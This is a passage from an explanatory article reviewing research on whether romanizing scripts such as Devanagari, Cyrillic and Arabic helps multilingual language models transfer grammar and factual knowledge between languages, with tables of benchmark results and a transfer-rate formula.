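| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Vietnamese | 82.0 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Japanese | 74.9 | 71.7 | 73.6 |

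In the first four languages, the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs. Even Vietnamese, which loses its tone marks in plain letters, was unaffected, presumably because the surrounding words usually show which word is meant.

The results for Hindi, Arabic and Russian help test whether some scripts are inherently harder for a model. Each model was trained on one language with a tokenizer made for it, so its script was as familiar as Latin letters would have been. Devanagari was no handicap under those conditions. If it is a disadvantage in a multilingual model, the cause must be that the model and its tokenizer were trained on little Devanagari text, or that the script separates languages written in it from those written in other scripts.

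Romanization did lower scores for Chinese and Japanese. Many Chinese characters have the same pronunciation, so different words can end up with the same spelling. Scores fell most on finding names, where Chinese dropped from 75.4% in the original script to 68.1% in plain letters and 71.4% in letters with accents. Many of those test items are very short and give little context for telling such words apart. On inference, which uses whole sentences, Chinese romanized with accents scored 74.7%, almost the same as in the original script.

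The Japanese figures may partly reflect conversion errors. In the sample sentence that Ebing and colleagues print, both programs turn 人 ("person") into *ren*, the Chinese pronunciation, instead of the Japanese *hito*. The Japanese model therefore trained on a mixture of Japanese and Chinese readings that nobody writes. A better program might merge a different set of words and lose less.

The team also trained a model on all six languages together, because shared tokens can help a model transfer what it learns between languages but can also confuse it. The joint model averaged 76.9% in the original scripts and 75.8% when romanized, with most of the difference in Chinese and Japanese. The team found no evidence that shared tokens made the languages interfere with one another. Moving from single-language models to the joint one lowered scores by about half a point more in Latin letters than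 in the original scripts, but that is within the variation between runs. Romanization didn't help either. The six languages are mostly unrelated and each had plenty of text, so they had little to gain from each other.

### When does a common script help related languages?

Zhang and colleagues chose languages that should benefit more. They used four pairs: English and Spanish, Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. In every pair except the first, the two languages are related but use different scripts. Unlike the encoders, their models predict the next token, as chatbots do.

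Before the main experiment, the team trained a small model on each language pair and measured how well learning to classify voice assistant requests in one language carried over to the other. The table shows the best score, in percent, for each pair and written form.

| Pair | Original scripts | Phonetic alphabet | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | 59 | 33 | 58 |
| Russian and Polish | 49 | 48 | 61 |
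| Tamil and Malayalam | 21 | 50 | 57 |
| Hindi and Urdu | 3 | 40 | 4 |

The last row shows most clearly that a common script may not be enough. Hindi and Urdu are so close that their speakers understand one another in conversation, yet putting both in Latin letters barely helped. Written Urdu normally leaves out short vowels, and letter-by-letter conversion can't restore them, so the word for "book" may come out as *kitaab* from Hindi and *ktab* from Urdu. The phonetic version makes the two languages look alike, and it raised the score to 40%.

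A shared alphabet helped little here until the words were also spelled alike. This is better evidence for token sharing than a comparison across many languages can provide, because the two languages and their text stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, because each figure is the best of several attempts with a small model. On a second task, inference, romanized Hindi and Urdu reached 51%, compared with 34% in the original scripts and 64% in the phonetic alphabet, so the shared alphabet alone may have helped somewhat.

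### Does the advantage grow with model size?

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on all eight languages together, with 467 million, 709 million and 1.03 billion parameters. Most of these parameters are in the tables that store the vocabulary, and without them the models have 83 million, 197 million and 387 million parameters.

Romanized text gave higher average scores than the original scripts or the phonetic alphabet at every model size. The team concludes that its advantage over the original scripts widens as models grow. To check this, the next table shows the romanized score minus the original-script score. The models were not pretrained on Arabic, Bengali, French or Greek, and there were no Greek summaries. Summary scores measure how much a model's summary of a news article overlaps with one written by a person.

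| Task | 467 million | 709 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Languages in pretraining** | | | |
| Inference | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| Voice-assistant requests | +5.7 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Summaries | +5.9 | +4.0 | +3.4 |
| **Languages absent from pretraining** | | | |
| Inference | +1.6 | +6.2 | +6.3 |
| Requests, fine-tuned in the language | +14.4 | +7.1 | +9.0 |
| Requests, not fine-tuned in the language | +5.9 | +8.2 | +10.3 |
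| Summaries | +3.8 | +3.5 | +4.0 |

The advantage clearly grows with model size in only two of the seven rows, both for languages absent from pretraining. In languages the models were trained on, it was smaller in the largest model than in the smallest on all three tasks. One reason could be that larger models get better at connecting scripts on their own, as Karne found for the two forms of Serbian. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but these results give no reason to expect the advantage to grow in languages a model was trained on.

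The effect is strongest in Bengali, which is related to Hindi but has its own script. On requests, without fine-tuning in the language, the largest model scored 3.6% in Bengali script and 31.2% in Latin letters. In Arabic, whose script was already in the model's training data from Urdu, the score fell from 15.7% to 13.3% with Latin letters.

### Why did English improve?

The largest romanized model scored 2.6 points higher on English inference, even though the romanization program leaves English text unchanged. French, which loses only its accents, gained 5.9 points, more than Greek or Arabic. English and French already use the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't have been holding either of them back.

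English may benefit from languages whose words it can now share. The vocabulary may also have more room for useful English entries because it has to cover only one alphabet.

An older experiment makes the first possibility less certain. *Investigating Lexical Sharing in Multilingual Machine Translation for Indian Languages* (2023) converted Gujarati into Devanagari so that it would share a script with Hindi in a translation model. The score for translating Hindi into English fell by 8.6% even though the Hindi text hadn't changed, so sharing tokens can evidently hurt a language as well as help it.

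The tokenizer may also have put the original scripts at a disadvantage in the newer study. Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam needed about three times as many tokens in their own scripts as in Latin letters. In the experiments by Ebing and colleagues, Hindi needed almost the same number of tokens in either script when it had its own tokenizer, and only 8% more in Devanagari when six languages shared one. Devanagari therefore doesn't inherently need three times as many tokens. The difference may come from a common default setting that splits words at vowel signs, which Indian scripts use constantly. Romanization might have had a smaller lead if the tokenizer had kept those words whole.

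### Changing the script after pretraining

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most earlier work converted text for models that already existed. *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (2020), by Muller and colleagues, tried this with mBERT, an early multilingual model. As *Scripts Through Time* recounts, converting Uyghur from Arabic to Latin letters helped considerably, because mBERT could then use what it had learned from Turkish, a related language. Converting Mingrelian to Latin letters made performance worse. mBERT had trained on Georgian, which is related to Mingrelian and uses the same script.

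Later researchers looked for the reasons and for ways to avoid the harm. Moosa and colleagues (2023) compared models' internal representations and token counts for closely related Indian languages. TransliCo (2024) keeps the original script but trains a model further so that it represents a sentence and its transliteration alike. Other work from that time put both the original text and its transliteration in the prompt. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) points out that it was still unclear why methods like TransliCo work without any translated text. According to *Scripts Through Time*, closer internal representations don't reliably improve results on tasks, and few researchers have tested transliteration in models that generate text.

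Zhang and colleagues did test a low-compute version of romanization in such models, by taking the ones pretrained in the original scripts and fine-tuning them on romanized examples. The table shows the largest model's scores on voice-assistant requests.

| Language | Original script throughout | Romanized only for fine-tuning | Romanized throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.7 | 57.1 | 86.3 |
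| Tamil | 82.3 | 52.5 | 82.3 |
| Russian | 83.6 | 61.6 | 86.3 |
| Spanish | 82.2 | 75.4 | 85.9 |
| Average of eight languages | 82.9 | 64.0 | 84.9 |

The model had learned Hindi in Devanagari, so a late switch to Latin letters made much of that learning hard to use. More exposure to Latin letters in general didn't make up for losing the familiar written form. Much the same is true of the romanized Hindi that people type.

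Romanization should help more when a model knows little of the original script. To test this, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on English, on the same requests. In the largest version they tried, romanization raised the average score from 45.0% to 60.9% and the Russian score from 40.0% to 59.1%.

Late romanization did, however, improve the multilingual model's summaries in English and Spanish by a few points. In languages absent from the model's pretraining, it slightly raised inference scores but lowered scores on requests. Still, developers have little reason to romanize text afterwards if their model already handles the script.

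### A model that reads pictures of text

All these experiments change the tokenizer along with the script. Some models have no tokenizer. They receive text as an image cut into small squares and learn to fill in the missing ones. These models can't split a script into too many tokens, but the script can still be unfamiliar to them.

Zhang, de Lhoneux and Poelman (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, adapted a model of this kind that had been trained only on English to Tibetan. They trained it further on images of text in one other language, using the same number of images for each language they tried, then fine-tuned it on Tibetan tasks. To measure how much each language's writing resembles Tibetan, they compared the density of ink, the number of characters that fit in an image and the number of codes a computer uses to store those characters.

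By this measure, Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, is closest to Tibetan, followed by Khmer, Nepali, Chinese and Burmese. The model scored 41.7% on classifying Tibetan news without further training. It reached 53.4% after training on Dzongkha, 47.7% after Nepali and 46.2% after Burmese, which fits the order of similarity. But it reached 50.9% after Chinese, which is less similar to Tibetan than Nepali is. Dzongkha also helped most with finding names, while Khmer helped least despite being the second most similar. Scores for identifying parts of speech barely changed, whichever language the team used.

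Dzongkha is a weak test of visual similarity because it is closely related to Tibetan and uses the same script. It even helped more with news than the same amount of Tibetan text, which gave a score of 50.6%. Zhang, de Lhoneux and Poelman think the Dzongkha text was of better quality. The measure also captures little about the shapes of letters, since two scripts can have equally dense ink and look nothing alike.

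The study does show that models without a tokenizer still need data. Glot500, which has an ordinary tokenizer and was trained on Tibetan, scored 62.1% on news and 82.6% on names, better than any of the image-reading models. It also had far more training text overall, so the comparison can't show which approach is better.

### Would romanization help a frontier model?

Frontier models differ from these small ones mainly in how much text they were trained on. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, script generally mattered more for languages absent from pretraining than for those included in it. Ebing and colleagues tested only languages in their models' training data, and script made almost no difference except in Chinese and Japanese. They doubt that larger models would fundamentally change their findings. Frontier models have been trained on plenty of Hindi,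 Arabic and Russian, so romanizing those languages would probably help little, and romanizing Chinese could hurt performance.

The gains are more likely to carry over to a language with very little text if it has a larger relative in a different script. There, a frontier model may be in much the same position as the small models were in Bengali. This also fits the claim that a familiar written form reduces the need for data. But Bengali, Greek, French and Arabic are not small languages. The researchers deliberately left them out of pretraining and still had good conversion programs and plenty of examples for fine-tuning, both of which a small language may lack.

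Developers who trained a model on romanized text would also have to convert its output back to the original script, since someone who writes to a chatbot in Tamil expects an answer in Tamil script. Romanized text can't always be converted back correctly. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this step. They compared romanized summaries with romanized references, so the summary scores leave out any errors that conversion would add.

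None of the three studies varied both the script and the amount of text in a language. Zhang and colleagues show that a shared script can help a model use text from related languages, but not how much more text in the language itself would have the same effect.

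## Why does knowledge learned in one script often fail to appear in another?

An exchange rate between languages would express how much extra text a shared script is worth. The earlier formula for help from other languages contains one. In a simplified form, without the adjustment for repeated text, the useful data for a language L is:

D_eff(L) = D_L + Σ t(j, L) × D_j

D is the amount of text in a language, and Σ adds up the products for every other language j. The transfer rate t(j, L) is the transfer weight described earlier, which is the value of a token of j relative to a token of L.

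The formula combines the two explanations for weak performance. The D terms are amounts of data, and t may depend on whether two languages share a script or tokens. Even a tiny t can matter when the other language is English. At a t of 0.001, the 2.8 trillion English tokens in the ATLAS web collection would add the equivalent of 2.8 billion Swahili tokens, nearly four times what Swahili has of its own. At 0.00001, they would add the equivalent of 28 million, less than 4% of Swahili's own total.

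The formula simplifies by treating t as a fixed number for each pair of languages. The true rate probably changes with the size of the model and the mixture of training text, and it may be higher for grammar than for facts. Researchers have studied transfer most closely for facts, because they can often tell which language a fact came from. If a model's training text describes a Serbian monastery only in Serbian, for example, they can test transfer by asking the model about the monastery in English.

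### Local knowledge in translation

The estimate that a shared script is worth 12 to 13 points comes from *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn tested five open reasoning models from 2025 on two sets of questions, ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, about subjects that people write about mainly in one language. The models had to answer each question both in its source language and in translation.

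The regression predicts whether an answer is correct based on which model gave it, the source language, the model's reading ability in the question's language, and whether the source and question languages are the same, belong to the same family or share a script. A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. After accounting for script, neither a shared family nor asking in the source language had a significant effect.

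Whether two texts share a script is separate from how familiar a model is with either script. A Japanese question about a Japanese town counts as a match and its English translation as a mismatch, even though models have trained on more Latin script than any other. Low exposure to a script therefore can't explain this result. The difficulty is in transferring knowledge from one script to another, even if the model handles both well.

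The team measured reading ability with Belebele, a test that gives a passage containing the answer to each question. The reading score was the strongest predictor. A rise of one standard deviation in it went with 9 to 10 more points of accuracy, compared with about 6 for the script variable. Since a model's reading score depends partly on how well it handles the script, controlling for that score also removes any harm the script does to reading, so the 12 to 13 points are an additional effect on knowledge.

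But reading scores don't show how often each fact appeared in each language. Spanish web pages probably mention Portuguese towns more often than Japanese pages do, so a model may answer questions about those towns better in Spanish because it was trained on the facts in Spanish. Part of the apparent effect of script could come from this difference in training data.

### Supplying the name

Bandarkar and colleagues suspected that models fail to connect the two written forms of a name. To test this, they wrote the first sentence of each model's reasoning. One version of the sentence gave the main name in the question as it appears in the source language, and the other stopped before the name. The table shows accuracy on ECLeKTic.

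| Model | Different scripts, no name | Different scripts, with name | Same script, no name | Same script, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 26.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

The name helped more when the scripts differed. On average, it reduced the gap between the two kinds of question from 6.5 points to 5, so failure to recognise names explains about a quarter of the gap. These gaps are only about half the size of the regression's estimate. The regression adjusts for reading ability and question difficulty. Its average accuracy is much higher, at 45%, so the two analyses probably also score answers differently.

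Some of the names may have been hard to recognise. An obscure monastery may have no agreed spelling in another script, so even an expert may not be able to tell which one the translated question means. Bandarkar and colleagues accept that this could inflate the regression's estimate, but argue that it doesn't affect the second experiment, which compares the same questions with and without the original name. But adding the original name also fixes a badly translated question, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the translation was at fault.

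The team also fine-tuned two of the models on a few hundred examples in which the model reasons about what the original name might have been. In one example, the question, in Hungarian, is about the release of "Dzeelda", and the model infers that this is probably the video game Zelda. The examples were meant to teach this habit rather than new facts. Accuracy rose most on questions that crossed scripts, which suggests that the models had stored some answers but failed to retrieve them. The gains were small, though. Qwen3 30B went from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic.

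### Does a model store a fact once or several times?

A model that gives the same right answer in English and Russian may have stored the fact once, in a form that both languages use, or separately for each language. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tried to tell which by editing parameters so that the models gave a chosen wrong answer, such as a different birthplace for Bach. If a model stores the fact once, an edit made in English should also change its answer in Russian.

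Researchers edited 500 known facts in each of 13 languages, using models with about 7 billion parameters. The edits spread mainly between languages with the same script. In Mistral, a model trained mostly on English, an average of 37.6% of edits carried over to other languages in the same script. Between languages with different scripts, the highest average was 8.4%, in BLOOM.

Matching answers in two languages were poor evidence that the models stored the facts in one shared place. What the models knew in a Cyrillic language overlapped more with what they knew in Latin-script languages than with what they knew in other Cyrillic languages. Yet when a fact was edited in one Cyrillic language, the change spread more readily to other Cyrillic languages than to Latin-script ones. The models had apparently learned many of the same facts separately in each script.

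Two details weaken the case that script itself is the cause. The editing methods change the answer that the model associates with a name, so an edit may spread from English to French just because both write *Bach*. Ifergan and colleagues also wrongly classify Hindi and Bengali as sharing a script. Edits spread relatively well between these two languages in BLOOM and Mistral, so knowledge can evidently spread more easily between closely related languages even without a common script.

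### Counting exposures to invented facts

None of these experiments controlled how often a model had encountered each fact. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did so by inventing facts and adding them to the training text. One of them is that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. The experiment had four steps:

1. They created 2,048 such facts and had a language model write 200 to 300 short texts about each one in every language, such as advertisements and forum replies.
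2. They divided the facts into 16 groups. Each group appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the other, so that every combination occurred once.
3. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in the two languages, with the invented facts mixed in.
4. They tested each fact in both languages with multiple-choice questions that were not in the training text.

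For a test in language A, they then fitted a regression:

accuracy = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B. β_A is the accuracy gained from each exposure in the language of the test, and β_B is the gain from each exposure in the other language. The ratio between them is the cross-lingual equivalence score:

CL_eq = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means an exposure in either language is equally useful, and 0% means exposures in the other language don't help at all. The score divided by 100 is the transfer rate t for a single fact.

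In a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, a thousand English exposures raised accuracy on the English questions by about 49 points. A thousand Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3 points, or 0.64% as much. The average over both directions was 0.9%, so 1,000 exposures in one language were worth about 9 in the language of the questions. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9% for English and Arabic, which would make 1,000 exposures worth 59.

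These numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the true value could be zero or several times larger. The regression also assumes a straight line, but accuracy rises quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off. A curved version fits better and gives 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curved version doesn't reliably isolate the ratio. The larger model shares more than the small one in the straight-line version but slightly less in the curved one, so there is little evidence here that size helps.

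### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, vocabulary and script, and any of these could block transfer. To rule most of them out, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English. They gave every token in the vocabulary a duplicate with a different number, then wrote half the text with the originals and half with the duplicates. The copies had the same grammar, word boundaries and amount of text, and differed only in their tokens.

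The score was −2.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model scored −1.5%, and a model trained on identical text in both copies scored −0.1%. The team attributes negative scores to chance and treats them as zero. Separate tokens were enough to stop facts from transferring between the copies, even though the copies did not differ in language or amount of data.

The team then let the copies share various things. A model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training.

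| What the two copies share | CL_eq |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.6% |
| The same tokens, but with different meanings | −2.6% |
| A fifth of the numbers in each embedding | 8.6% |
| Half of the numbers in each embedding | 82.7% |
| The 2% most frequent tokens | 59.9% |
| Identical embeddings at the start of training only | 78.6% |

The most frequent 2% of tokens make up half of all running text, which explains why sharing so few of them had such a large effect. The second row matters for the question of script because the copies used exactly the same symbols with different meanings, and no facts transferred between them.

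Results for the copies don't always hold for real languages. For example, replacing individual words with their counterparts from the other copy in 60% of the documents raised the score to 71.8%, but with the same method, English and Arabic reached 2.2% at most. Each score comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs.

### Arabic in English words

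For a real pair of languages, Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a large dictionary but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. One sentence became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". A program can reverse the replacement, so users would still read and write ordinary Arabic.

| How the model received Arabic | CL_eq |
|---|---|
| In Arabic script | 0.9% |
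| Romanized | −0.3% |
| In English words, from a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% |
| In English words with the right meanings | 12.6% |

Mapping the words by meaning raised the score by 11.7 points over ordinary Arabic (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 16.1), and raised the Russian score from 1.9% to 23.3%. The mapped Arabic took 30% more tokens than the original, so the model trained on fewer Arabic documents, yet it still transferred more knowledge. Longer token sequences can't have been the main obstacle.

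The benefit was smaller from English to Arabic, the direction that matters more to Arabic speakers because so much knowledge is in English. Facts from English text became available in Arabic at a rate of only 7.3%, meaning that 1,000 exposures in English had the same effect as 73 in Arabic. The rate from Arabic to English was 17.9%.

Word mapping changes far more than the script, because its dictionary came from another language model and gives the trained model translations it would otherwise have to learn. Romanization tests the effect of script more directly, and it made no measurable difference. These results suggest that a common alphabet helps facts transfer between two languages only if it gives them shared tokens with the same meaning.

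### How often does the fact appear in the language itself?

A study of a larger model gives more weight to the amount of text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, Liu and colleagues counted the documents that contain both of its names, such as "France" and "Paris". Across all languages, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of a right answer. They conclude that how often a fact appears in the training text is the main driver of recall, regardless of language, and that transfer from English plays a limited part.

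The link between frequency and recall also holds within individual languages, but is less informative for those not written in the Latin alphabet, where most of the facts are rare. The team looked for the frequency above which the model usually recalls a fact, and used it to predict which facts the model would recall. The table leaves out facts whose names are identical in two of the languages.

| Language | Facts recalled | Recalled facts that the rule missed |
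|---|---|---|
| English | 747 of 914 (82%) | 7 |
| Catalan | 384 of 950 (40%) | 359 |
| Russian | 336 of 1,084 (31%) | 319 |
| Arabic | 210 of 1,197 (18%) | 209 |

In Arabic, the rule was right 83% of the time, but only because it predicted failure for every fact except one. The model recalled 209 Arabic facts that the rule classed as too rare.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English. But many concern continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so guessing may account for some. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) supports this suspicion. In that study, researchers continued pretraining a model on Persian text from which they had removed certain facts. When they also removed the cues that make answers easy to guess, only a small fraction of what the model knew from English was available in Persian. For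 subjects that are rare in English text, the results were close to chance.

Script matters in OLMo as well. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean stopped improving very early in training, while Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving. Greek also levelled off early despite being related to English, while the unrelated Turkish kept improving. The model recalled a larger share of facts in Catalan than in Russian, even though Liu and colleagues describe Russian as comparatively well represented in the training text.

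The counts depend on script as well as on the amount of data in each language. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the French count includes every English document that mentions both, while the Arabic count includes only documents in Arabic script. A fact can therefore look frequent in French because of English text, and if a model learned the fact from that text and can recall it in French, the knowledge has transferred between the languages.

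The finding about frequency is thus compatible with a barrier between scripts, because a barrier to transfer would look like a shortage of data. If t is close to zero, D_eff is little more than D_L, so the number of times a fact appears in the language itself determines whether the model learns it.

### When one language dominates

Gaber and colleagues trained every bilingual model on equal amounts of two languages, whereas most large models train on far more English than any other language. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) found that the balance between languages makes a large difference. Schäfer and colleagues also trained small models on two copies of English with separate tokens, but they measured how well the models predicted text instead of testing facts.

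For each language, they estimated how many tokens a model trained on that language alone would need to predict it equally well. Dividing this by the number of tokens the bilingual model had trained on in that language gives an efficiency, e. A value of 2 means that the second language doubled the value of the text. In the formula above, D_eff is then e × D_L, so the transfer rate is:

t = (e − 1) × D_L / D_j

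The table applies this to the copy of English, or the French, that made up half or a tenth of the training text.

| Language and its share | Tokens shared with English | Efficiency | Transfer rate t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of English, 50% | No | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| Copy of English, 10% | No | 2.08 | 0.12 |
| French, 50% | No | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| French, 10% | No | 1.05 | 0.006 |
| French, 50% | Yes | 0.88 | −0.12 |
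| French, 10% | Yes | 1.27 | 0.03 |

With equal amounts of text, the two copies interfered with each other. When one copy had nine times as much text as the other, the smaller one benefited, even though the two shared no tokens. Matching tokens in the two copies also developed more similar embeddings. Separate tokens therefore don't always block transfer completely.

The benefit was much weaker for French, and sharing tokens raised it about fivefold. It shrank with longer training, until the efficiency for French fell below 1. Larger models benefited more. These changes are the main reason to treat a fixed t as a simplification.

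The near-zero scores for invented facts may therefore depend partly on the equal split, since Gaber and colleagues didn't test an unequal one. OLMo was trained mostly on English and still recalled few facts in Arabic or Greek, which is some evidence that imbalance alone doesn't solve the problem. But none of these studies counted exposures to invented facts in a model trained mostly on one language.

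### Does structure transfer while facts don't?

Gaber and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which languages developed a similar internal structure without sharing any tokens. To reconcile this with their own results, they propose that structure can align across languages while facts stay separate.

The model arranged the tokens in both copies of English in much the same way, so *cat* would be close to *dog* in each. But *cat* in one copy was no closer to *cat* in the other than to an unrelated word.

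Similar structure doesn't prove transfer, though. The two halves of the model were no more alike than models the team had trained separately, so the model may just have learned the same patterns twice. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) describes the same kind of duplication and points out that it wastes capacity. In the small models studied in that paper, early multilingual learning was almost entirely separate for each language.

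Better evidence comes from perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Adding Arabic to the English training text lowered the small model's perplexity in English from 20.5 to 19.5, even though almost no facts transferred between the languages. Something other than facts must have helped, plausibly grammar and general patterns of writing. These recur in millions of sentences, so the model has many chances to match them up, but to transfer a fact about Arqous it has to link two written forms of one rare name.

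But the line between structure and facts isn't sharp. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) reports that switching off the neurons a model used to recall a fact in one language also damaged recall of that fact in other languages, though usually much less, so the languages shared part of the stored knowledge. When OLMo recalled a rare fact correctly, its internal representation of that fact was closer to the English one. But the representations of facts it got wrong also moved closer to English during training, without any improvement in recall. Similar representations seem to help recall but don't guarantee it.

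Facts probably transfer between scripts less often than general patterns do, and facts about rare names least often. That would also fit with some models handling Amharic verb agreement almost perfectly, even though few other languages use its script.

### Why romanization can still help related languages

Romanizing Arabic did not improve the transfer of facts, but models pretrained on romanized text did much better in Bengali. Gaber and colleagues attribute the difference to cognates, words that two languages inherited from a common source. When Hindi and Bengali are both written in Latin letters, many words with the same meaning also have similar spellings, so the languages share meaningful tokens. English and Arabic have few cognates, so romanization gives them little more than a common set of letters.

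The earlier results for Hindi and Urdu fit this explanation, because a common alphabet helped much more once the same words were also spelled alike.

The Arabic test may also have been unusually unfavorable to romanization. It used the Buckwalter system, which replaces each Arabic letter with one keyboard character and leaves out short vowels, as ordinary Arabic spelling does. *Obama* becomes *>wbAmA*, which would share few or no tokens with the English spelling. A system that spelled names as English does might allow more facts to transfer, even between unrelated languages.

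Gaber and colleagues didn't measure whether facts transfer between closely related languages, so their explanation for why romanization works is untested. An experiment could add invented facts to Hindi and Urdu text, first in the original scripts, then in Latin letters, and finally in a common spelling. This would show whether knowledge transfers because the words match.
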